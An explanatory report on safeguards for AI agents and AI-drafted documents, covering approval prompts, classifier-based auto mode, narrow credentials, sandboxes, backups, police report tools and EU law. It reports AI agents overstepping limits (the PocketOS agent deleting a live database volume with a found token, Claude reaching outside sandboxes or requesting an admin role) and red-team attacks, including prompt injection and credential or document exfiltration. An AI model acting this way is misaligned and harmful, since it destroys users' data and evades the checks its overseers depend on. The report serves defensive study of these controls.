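Neither side disputes that Railway's website let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, while deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Another customer had run into this difference eleven days before. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, a user describes deleting the volume with the live data while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour window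 covered only deletions made on the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to every deletion.

A token without permission to delete would have stopped the PocketOS agent, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane reverse the deletion. An approval prompt might not have helped, because although the command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers, nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. The forum user chose the wrong volume even while trying to fix a problem with those two volumes.

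### What approval prompts catch

The most detailed evidence on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. The agent originally asked for permission before it ran most commands or changed a file. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

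Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. To test whether people read them, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. A classifier, here a language model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

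Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A more attentive reviewer might add more, but here too, multiplying the two failure rates would overstate how well the two checks worked together.

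Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, and so could a long run of harmless commands, since people searching images miss rare targets after a long run of images without one.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the product that the classifier makes less tedious to use. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so a developer guarding a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors the classifier, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.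 A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so the approval method may not explain all of the difference.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Some users had written rules that allowed any Python program to run without approval, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

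Prompts about larger decisions may get more attention. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. People also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so this rate does not show that users were good at spotting danger.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. They have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works. This can work well when an agent drifts off course over several minutes, but nobody was likely to interrupt the PocketOS agent within nine seconds.

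### Software that approves the agent's actions

Anthropic's classifier replaces most approval prompts in auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. File searches and other actions that can't change anything run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. The classifier examines most other actions before they run. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's commentary, which might lead it to approve a dangerous step.

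The check has two stages. In Anthropic's March tests, the fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The slower second stage rechecked everything the first had blocked, which reduced wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% of 10,000 but let more dangerous ones through. The complete system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

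Those 52 cases are the most relevant to the three incidents, because in all three an agent went too far while working on a legitimate task. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A careful person could make that distinction, but it is hard to put into a fixed rule.

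After a block, the session continues, and the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the program asks the user. Wrongly blocking an ordinary action therefore usually means only that the agent has to try again.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier. After Anthropic made improvements, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result is probably due mostly to the models themselves.

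The classifier is a Claude model, so it ranks with other checking models near the bottom of the engineering level. In March Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. After making it the default, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Narrow credentials

A narrow credential works even when the model, the classifier and the user are all wrong, because the service receiving the request rejects it. Yue's agent needed permission to read mail, and PocketOS's stored token needed permission to change web addresses, but neither needed permission to delete anything.

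Credentials are safer still if the agent never holds them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code gives the agent a limited credential that only an intermediary program accepts. When the agent tries to save code to a shared project, the intermediary checks that the code is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within the project) before it attaches the real credential and passes the request on. An agent that searched through files, as the one at PocketOS did, would not find the real credential.

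The main weakness is that a person has to choose the permissions, often while hurrying to get something working. An agent may also choose badly when it sets up access itself. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt, so a weaker control protected the set-up of a stronger one.

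A narrow credential also does not prevent misuse of the permissions it grants. An agent allowed to edit customer records can still fill them with wrong addresses. Some services offer only a few broad permissions, so even the safest option allows more than the task requires.

### Sandboxes

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on what the agent, and any program it starts, can reach. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with free network access could send private files to an attacker, and an agent that could change any file could alter the system to get network access.

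When Claude Code's sandbox is on, the agent can read files and change those in its working folder, but it needs the user's permission to make network connections. It works mostly without interruption within these limits, and Anthropic found that approval prompts fell by 84%. A session that once produced 50 prompts would produce about eight. Users might read the remaining prompts more carefully, though Anthropic has not reported whether they do.

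Under these settings, the agent could still have read the file that contained the PocketOS token. The network limit would have stopped the request to Railway, unless someone had already approved connections to Railway for other work.

Sandboxes are most valuable when the user makes the mistake. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like ordinary work. One step told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing suspicious to detect, but limits on file access or network connections would have stopped the theft.

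An approved connection can still carry stolen data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, must be able to contact Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each request used as well as its destination.

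A person can undo a sandbox's protection too. Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox if the user agrees, so protection again depends on a reviewer who may be tired. Cowork at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), with no way to grant exceptions, but any fault when the machine started made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the part that handles conversation with the user out of the virtual machine and left the code that the agent runs in it. Isolation also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

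Anthropic has seen Claude models reach outside a sandbox to complete a task. Its engineers found that widely used sandboxing software worked well and that the parts they had built themselves were more likely to fail. This is a reason to prefer established tools, even if they are less convenient.

### Separate backups and delayed deletion

Backups and delayed deletion limit the harm from an agent's mistakes but do not prevent the mistakes. They are engineering controls in the sense that the copying and the delay happen automatically, but someone still has to notice the loss and restore the data.

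A backup protects against deletion only if the same action cannot delete it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how a human mistake led Google Cloud to delete the account of UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund. UniSuper kept copies in two regions, but both belonged to that account and were deleted with it. It recovered because it had another backup with a different company. When an agent is involved, the backup should also be inaccessible with any credentials the agent can find.

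Even a separate backup may be out of date. The three-month-old backup that PocketOS restored had none of the bookings its customers needed that weekend. More frequent backups reduce this loss, and practice restorations show whether the backups work and how long recovery takes.

Delayed deletion keeps the most recent data. When someone deletes a volume, Railway now hides it for 48 hours before erasing it, and Replit keeps a removed database for seven days. These delays protect against mistakes by people as well as agents, and one would have helped the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April.

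A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends before Monday morning. PocketOS's customers noticed the loss on Saturday, but a company that closes at weekends might not notice in time. Recovery can also fail within the grace period. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes reconnecting a deleted volume and still being unable to access its data.

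These delays do not cover many harmful changes. Replit's seven days apply only when a whole database is removed, so a user who loses rows or tables from an existing database needs another way to recover them. If an agent overwrites correct figures with wrong ones, there may be no sign that anything is missing, and newer backups will include the errors until someone notices them.

Some actions cannot be undone. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but nobody can recall a confidential file that an attacker has copied. An agent that handles such material needs limits on what it can read and where it can send data, because restoring a backup does not reverse a leak.

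## When human review is the right control and how to strengthen it

Restricting an agent's credentials can stop it from deleting a database, but no permission setting can determine whether a letter refusing someone a benefit is fair. Manheim and Homewood explain that software can enforce a limit only if somebody can define it in advance, as engineers do for a fuel pump. When the definition is incomplete, as it is for much of what language models write, a person has to judge cases as they come up.

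### What a person can add

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI-written police reports, gives a medical example. An AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard. A simple automatic check could have accepted this description because the word "needles" appeared in the conversation. A doctor who had been in the room would probably have seen that it was wrong.

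People also notice errors that nobody thought to test for. Kelley (2025), in *AI Witness*, describes a demonstration of Draft One, Axon's software that drafts police reports from body camera audio. An intern in Arvada, Colorado, played the victim of a car theft and spelled out her surname as Martines, but the software wrote "Martinez". She also said she had left a vape pen in the car, which appeared in the draft as a "bank pen". The officer corrected both errors. A programmer might have thought to check names that people spell out, but probably not to write a rule for "bank pen". Because the officer was demonstrating the software to a reporter, the episode is weak evidence of how many errors officers catch on an ordinary shift.

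Other arguments for review do not depend on what share of errors it catches. Someone who loses a benefit may have circumstances that no form covers, and may reasonably expect a person to listen and be able to change the result. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in an overseer's work. However, these are arguments for having a person make or reconsider the decision. A clerk who approves letters without reading them does not do this, and an appeal might do it as well as a check on every draft.

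Some documents also need an author who can answer for them. A defence lawyer can question a police officer in court about a report but cannot question a model. Under the default wording in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers who submit a report must type their name below a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

### Blame without power

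In 2019, the researcher M. C. Elish called the danger in such arrangements the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a badly designed automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers. Gaube and colleagues cite this work when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

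Whether blame is fair depends on what the reviewer could have done. Nothing prevented the lawyer who signed the Avianca filing from looking up the cases. But when a caseworker with five minutes for each letter misses a misread medical report, a proper check would have taken far longer than the office allowed. Disciplining the caseworker would not change the time limit that caused the error.

Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include people only as a formality, with no real provision for their judgement. They accept that human review can work, but they expect whoever designs it to make a substantive argument that it does, so the burden of proof falls on the organisation rather than the reviewer.

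### Conditions for an effective review

To make that argument, an organisation has to show that its reviewers have evidence from outside the output, the competence to judge the output, enough time, the power to stop it, and a reason to look closely. Gaube and colleagues group similar requirements under two tasks. To monitor a system, people need to receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and an action that is practical in the circumstances.

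The last requirement is easy to overlook. A caseworker may have formal authority to reject any letter, but can seldom use it if each rejection means writing a new letter by hand and missing the day's target. Gaube and colleagues cite productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one incentive that undermines oversight. When they applied their framework to hiring, they also found that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other.

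Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. In a benefits office where the model writes every decision, new caseworkers might never learn to write one. The office could have them decide some claims from scratch, which would also supply reliable answers for testing the model. Adding reviewers is no substitute because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, further review can correct a slip but cannot make up for reviewers who do not understand the material.

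A case can itself give a reviewer a reason to check. The Sydney nurses, for instance, may have asked for optional checks when they doubted a dose. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct letters has no such doubt, so the office may have to supply a reason.

The two frameworks use "oversight" differently. Gaube and colleagues count correcting a single output as human oversight. Manheim and Homewood call operational measures that act before or during use "control", and reserve "oversight" mainly for governance and for review after the event. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only through a control. A company that claims to have human oversight might therefore mean a person who can stop each output, or only a committee that reads a report every year.

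They also differ over how much real-time oversight can achieve. Manheim and Homewood consider it meaningless for a model's changes to complex software, because even the software's developers often do not understand the effects of a change. They recommend tests and formal guarantees instead. Gaube and colleagues write mostly about real-time oversight, but they concede that it may be infeasible where many models interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. Manheim and Homewood also consider tools that show how a model works critical for enabling oversight, whereas Gaube and colleagues say that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. The trials in which faulty explanations made physicians more likely to agree with an AI support Gaube and colleagues' view of explanations.

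### Measures that strengthen a review

Having reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's can make a check more independent. They then have to examine the evidence themselves, and a disagreement shows them where to look again. Tests of this have had mixed results, and many of the physicians in Chanda's experiment still gave up correct answers they had already recorded. Deciding first also repeats much of the work the model was meant to save, so it suits serious decisions better than routine letters.

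The office can measure its reviewers' detection rate by adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 35 out of 50, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, including the serious and subtle ones, or the test will measure how well reviewers catch easier errors.

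Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In the benefits office, where 2% of drafts contain an error, adding one draft with a planted error for every 50 ordinary drafts would raise the share with errors to about 4%. This could cause more false alarms, as in the image-search experiments, so the office should watch for letters that reviewers change wrongly. It also needs software that removes every planted error before letters go out to claimants.

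Reviewers' time is better used if the office selects letters for review by risk, as in the earlier calculation. Serious cases are usually easier to identify than incorrect letters, because the case record shows whether a letter refuses a payment. A model's uncertainty is a less reliable guide, because models can be confident and wrong.

Letters that bypass reviewers still need some checking, and a random sample can show how many are wrong. The sample has to be fairly large. If 74 letters in 10,000 contain errors, a random sample of 300 will include about two of them, and roughly one such sample in nine will include none by chance. At an hour per letter, checking the sample properly would take 300 hours, compared with 10,000 hours to check every letter as carefully.

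The evidence for workload limits and rotation is weaker. Testers in Anthropic's study became less vigilant over time, which suggests that shorter turns might help, but the study doesn't show whether a break or a fresh reviewer would restore the earlier detection rate. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so moving someone from reviewing drafts to interviewing claimants may do more good than moving them to another queue of drafts.

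Most of these measures are administrative controls if they exist only in a manual, but software can turn some of them into engineering controls. It can hide the model's draft until the reviewer has entered a decision, stop assigning letters once someone reaches the day's limit, or block a letter until the reviewer has opened the medical report it cites. Blocking the letter would have helped in the incidents where nobody seems to have opened the source. But a reviewer can open a file and close it again, or enter a careless decision to reveal the draft, so the quality of the judgement still depends on the person. Review would be harder to fake if the reviewer had to mark the passage that supports a refusal.

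### Draft One's safeguards

Axon's Draft One software combines several of these measures. After the officer stops recording, it transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report without using the video. The officer can add details to the draft, edit it or discard it.

Axon calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop", and its product page promises that nobody can submit a narrative without an officer's review and approval. In Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024), the product manager Noah Spitzer-Williams said that the company wanted to save officers time but also to include "enough friction points that they take all the steps seriously". Axon leaves police agencies to decide how much friction to have. The following settings come from its guide, and the last column is partly inference:

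| Safeguard | Setting | What the software does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked gaps for missing details | Built in | Blocks the report while a marker remains | An officer can delete the marker and add nothing |
| Planted errors | Optional | Blocks the report until the officer removes them | The errors are absurd and easy to spot |
| Minimum edits, from 10% to 40% of words | Optional | Blocks the report or only shows a warning | Moving words around counts as editing |
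| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On by default | Refuses to write a draft | Agencies can lift the limit, and officers enter the charge level themselves |
| Signed statement | Built in | Asks for a typed name before submission | An officer copying text into another system can take up to half the draft before signing |
| Storing the model's first draft | Off by default | Keeps the original text | Does not keep the officer's dictated additions or later edits |

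The planted errors are sentences such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". They can catch an officer who does not read the draft at all, but they do not measure whether officers notice real mistakes, because someone skimming for absurd sentences could easily miss "Martinez" and "bank pen". The audit entries that Axon describes do not include failed attempts to submit a report, so supervisors would not learn from them how often officers missed a planted sentence the first time. More realistic errors would give a better measure, but if a software fault left a planted false name in a report, that name could end up as evidence in a criminal case. Agencies could avoid this by testing officers on copies of old reports.

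The minimum-edit rule has a different flaw, which is that it measures editing, and editing is only loosely related to checking. With a threshold of 20%, an officer who receives an accurate 400-word draft still has to change 80 words and might introduce a mistake. An officer who receives an inaccurate draft can satisfy the rule by rearranging sentences.

Under another default, people in a newly created user role can read transcripts and use Draft One but cannot watch the video or hear the audio until an administrator allows it. An officer who was at the scene can still check the draft against memory. But because the model wrote the draft from the transcript, comparing the two will not show a reviewer which words the software transcribed incorrectly.

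### What police agencies chose

*Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying of the planted errors that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Kelley found that two Colorado departments, Arvada and Westminster, had turned the planted errors off, while two others, Frederick and Wheat Ridge, used them. An investigation in the magazine Mother Jones, summarised in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), found that many departments trying Draft One did not disclose that they used AI.

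Agencies also lifted the limits on serious cases. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that most agencies with the product at the time used it for every type of incident. Spitzer-Williams said that Draft One performed "just fine on felonies and arrests" and that the high stakes were Axon's only reason for wanting agencies to opt in. Where an agency keeps the limits, an officer could get around them by entering a less serious charge, although the audit trail would record the change.

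The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida was stricter. It allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge and required a disclosure in every report, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The disclosures let the office's staff find more than 3,000 Draft One reports from a period of about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require a disclosure, told EFF that they could not produce a list of such reports. Frederick kept the planted errors but turned off the automatic disclosure, so a department that uses one safeguard may not use another. These examples come from a few agencies, and nobody has published a count of how many agencies use each setting.

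Engineering controls can also fail. EFF obtained records in which Axon told the Frederick police that a bug had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

Agencies may turn safeguards off because they buy the product to save time. Arvada's spokesman told Kelley that the product had made report writing 50% to 60% more efficient, but the only randomised trial that the California committee knew of found no measurable time saving. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because, according to their deputy chief, reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved. This may mean the officers were reading the drafts. An agency that sees very large time savings should check how long its officers spend on each draft.

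### Objections that better review would not answer

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, chose elimination by refusing police narratives written with AI. Officers must swear that their reports are accurate, but the prosecutors expect some errors to be so small that officers will miss them.

Stanley's objection would apply even if officers caught every false statement in the draft. An officer's memory and a camera's recording are separate sources of evidence, and a report that retells the recording adds no new evidence. Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. Stanley proposes that officers record a spoken account, that software transcribe and tidy it, and that the agency keep the audio. This is a version of judging before seeing the model's answer, and it protects evidence and improves the check.

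Draft One already has some of the features this would need. Officers can dictate details before the model writes anything, and an agency can let them produce a draft from dictation alone. But Axon does not store the dictation, so a court cannot compare the officer's own words with the model's version.

### California's law

The California bill, SB 524, became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The state's public defenders sponsored it, and associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each such report must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.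 The agency must keep the model's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

The signature and the disclosure are administrative controls, and the signature adds little to what Draft One already prompted users to do. Keeping the first draft is a bigger change. Axon had deliberately not stored drafts, and one of its managers said it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF argued in 2025 that the product could not comply with the bill. Axon then planned to add a storage feature in December 2025 that agencies have to turn on.

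Stored drafts make it easier to assign responsibility. Without them, EFF warned, an officer who had lied in a report could blame the AI, and nobody could tell whether the officer or the AI had written the false sentence. An officer could also take the blame for an error the model made. The law treats only the signed report as the officer's statement, so the officer remains answerable for it, but a court can now see what the model contributed.

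An agency could also use the drafts to measure its officers' detection rate without planting errors. Auditors would compare a random sample of first drafts with the recordings, list the errors, and count how many the officers had corrected before signing. The law does not require such an audit or set a minimum time for review. It also applies only in California, and KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI to help write reports.

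## Judging laws and company policies by the ranking

California's law combines a signature, which is a weak control, with stored first drafts, which could show how well officers check their reports. Many written rules mix strong and weak controls like this. Five questions can help separate them. These questions are inferred from the hierarchy and the evidence on review, and have no official standing.

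1. What is the hazard, and whom can it harm?
2. Which controls does the rule require?
3. At what level of the hierarchy is each control?
4. Why does the rule not use a higher level?
5. What evidence shows that the review works?

Answering the second question requires close attention to the rule's verbs, because a rule that staff must be able to reject an output does not require them to read it. For the third question, a control is administrative if it works only when someone acts.

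The fourth question can have good answers. Nobody can write a program that recognises every unfair refusal, and giving up the model may be worse than accepting its errors. "A person will check it anyway" is not a good answer, because it assumes that the check works.

The fifth question puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the reviewer. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's draft AI law, argued that people should be used to monitor AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case. For a rule requiring review, the proof would be the rate at which reviewers catch realistic errors and a record of how many outputs they actually examined.

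Sullivan & Cromwell's AI policy failed to keep invented citations out of a bankruptcy filing. The hazard was a filing that misstated the law, which could mislead the court and damage the client's case. The firm's compulsory checks, training and citation review were all administrative controls, whereas an automatic citation lookup would have been an engineering control. The firm's training records do not show how many errors its lawyers would catch. The audit suggests keeping the compulsory checks, because someone still has to read the cases, but adding a lookup and testing how well the lawyers catch errors.

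The US federal appeals court that required human review of AI-assisted filings chose a control at the same level. A court could use a higher-level control by running a citation lookup on each filing as it arrives, which would work even if the lawyer had checked nothing.

### The EU AI Act's order of measures

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and imposes fewer duties on the rest. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The law divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and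 the deployer, which uses it.

The levels in this table are inferences from the wording of the act:

| Requirement | Level |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices (Article 5) | Elimination |
| Eliminating or reducing risks through design (Article 9) | Elimination, substitution or engineering |
| Mitigation and control of risks that providers cannot eliminate (Article 9) | Engineering or administrative |
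| Information and, where appropriate, training for deployers (Article 9) | Administrative |
| Enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Administrative |
| Enabling overseers to override or stop the system (Article 14) | Administrative, with a technical part |
| Confirmation by two people of certain biometric identifications (Article 14) | Administrative |

*Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires a provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then to control the risks it cannot eliminate, and then to inform and perhaps train the deployer. This order is close to the hierarchy of controls, but Article 9 groups elimination, substitution and built-in barriers into a single step without ranking them.

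The main gap is at the top of the ranking. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider does not have to ask whether a benefits office should use AI for decisions at all, just as the maker of a hydraulic press does not have to ask whether the factory needs one. Lawmakers answered that question for the practices they banned. For other uses, the closest requirement is a duty on some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start, which *AI and Human Oversight* describes. An assessment may persuade an office to drop a system, but the office does not have to justify using one.

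The act also leaves room for judgement about how far providers must reduce risks. The European Commission's 2021 draft required them to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The final wording requires them to do so as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must also be acceptable, but Article 9 does not specify to whom.

The article is stronger on evidence than most company policies. Providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds that they set in advance. However, a provider could meet this duty by testing the model without a caseworker, and the model's accuracy does not show how many of its errors a caseworker would notice.

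### Article 14 and the human overseer

*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. This makes it a backup to those requirements, as it would be under the hierarchy.

Article 14, however, does not rank stronger oversight measures above weaker ones. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A screen that hides the model's answer until the caseworker has recorded a decision would be a built-in measure. A line in the manual telling caseworkers to use their own judgment would be a cheaper measure for the deployer to carry out.

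The article requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Because these are abilities, a provider would not be in breach merely because an overseer never used them. A stop button is good engineering, but it protects people only if someone notices the problem and presses it in time. When Summer Yue noticed her agent deleting emails, she still had to run to the computer to stop it.

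Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to post a notice. A notice would be the weakest kind of administrative control, and the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training.

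The duty also falls mainly on the wrong party, the provider. Tiredness, workload and how accountable people are for their decisions can all contribute to automation bias, and the deployer has more control over these than the provider does. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should nevertheless have to deal with the causes they control. They also read the word "effectively" as requiring providers to check whether a warning worked, as well as give one.

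Enforcing this would be difficult. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. A regulator would need to examine many decisions or run an experiment that reproduces the working conditions. Sometimes people also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider defines unfair hiring as selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If a system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as unfair under that definition. But the difference is a single person, and an overseer who accepts the result might be deferring to the system or might have judged it fair.

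Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could look at the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. This evidence is easy to collect, though it can't show that a reviewer paid attention. A four-second approval of a ten-page assessment is hard to defend, but a reviewer who took ten minutes may have been away from the desk for most of that time.

They also warn that providers might design systems that encourage overseers to overrule the AI too often. In the benefits office, wrongly changing one correct letter in 70 would cancel out everything the reviewers caught.

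### When two people have to agree

Article 14's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a database of photographs. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Software could enforce the rule by withholding the result until both had responded, but it could not ensure that either of them checked the match carefully.

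Two checks are likely to be better than one, but how much better depends on what "separately" means in practice. If both reviewers start from the system's suggested match, both are primed by it. The photographs may also mislead them in the same way, since a system that searches for similar faces will tend to make its mistakes with people who look alike. The second check would then catch fewer false matches than an independent one. The checks would be more independent if each reviewer were asked to pick the person out of several similar photographs without knowing which one the system chose.

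EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match there can lead to an arrest or affect an asylum claim, so the exemption may remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm. Urgency is the obvious argument for the exemption, but a rule could allow urgent action and still require a second check soon afterwards.

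### When the duties start

Articles 9 and 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including public benefits, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

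The requirements will apply to systems already in use before the starting date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits office that installed its system before December 2027 and left the design alone could wait until that deadline.

Two other parts of the act were in force by December 2026, and they are at opposite ends of the hierarchy.

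The European Union's duty to promote AI literacy covers nearly any organisation that provides or uses AI systems. It originally required them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support their staff's learning, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. Both versions rely on training, and the injury research gives little reason to think that the stricter one would have prevented much harm by itself. By the ranking, postponing the design requirements in Article 9 is the more serious loss.

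The other is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It mostly concerns image and video generators, but it shows how a law can require controls from the upper levels. The ban on selling systems intended for this purpose is elimination. The law also bans general-purpose systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it.

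The regulation's preamble gives examples of those steps, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Removing harmful images from the training data reduces the hazard itself, and a filter is an engineering control. Training a model to refuse is harder to classify because it works without anyone's attention, but users may bypass it by rewording a request. The preamble also mentions procedures for acting on reports from the public, which are administrative and begin after the harm.

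The preamble sets an unusually high standard of evidence. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider of an image generator therefore has to be able to show that its filter works. Article 14 has no equivalent for human overseers. It requires the provider of a benefits system to make effective oversight possible, but doesn't explicitly require the provider to measure how effective that oversight is.

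The difference is partly justified. Almost everyone agrees on which images the ban should stop, and software can look for them, while a wrong benefits decision is harder to define. But an office can still plant known errors in a sample of drafts, so this difficulty is a poor reason not to measure errors at all.

### Green's case against oversight policies

The best-known criticism of laws that rely on human review, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), predates ChatGPT. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". That word means much the same as "effective" in Article 14, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats the two as synonyms.

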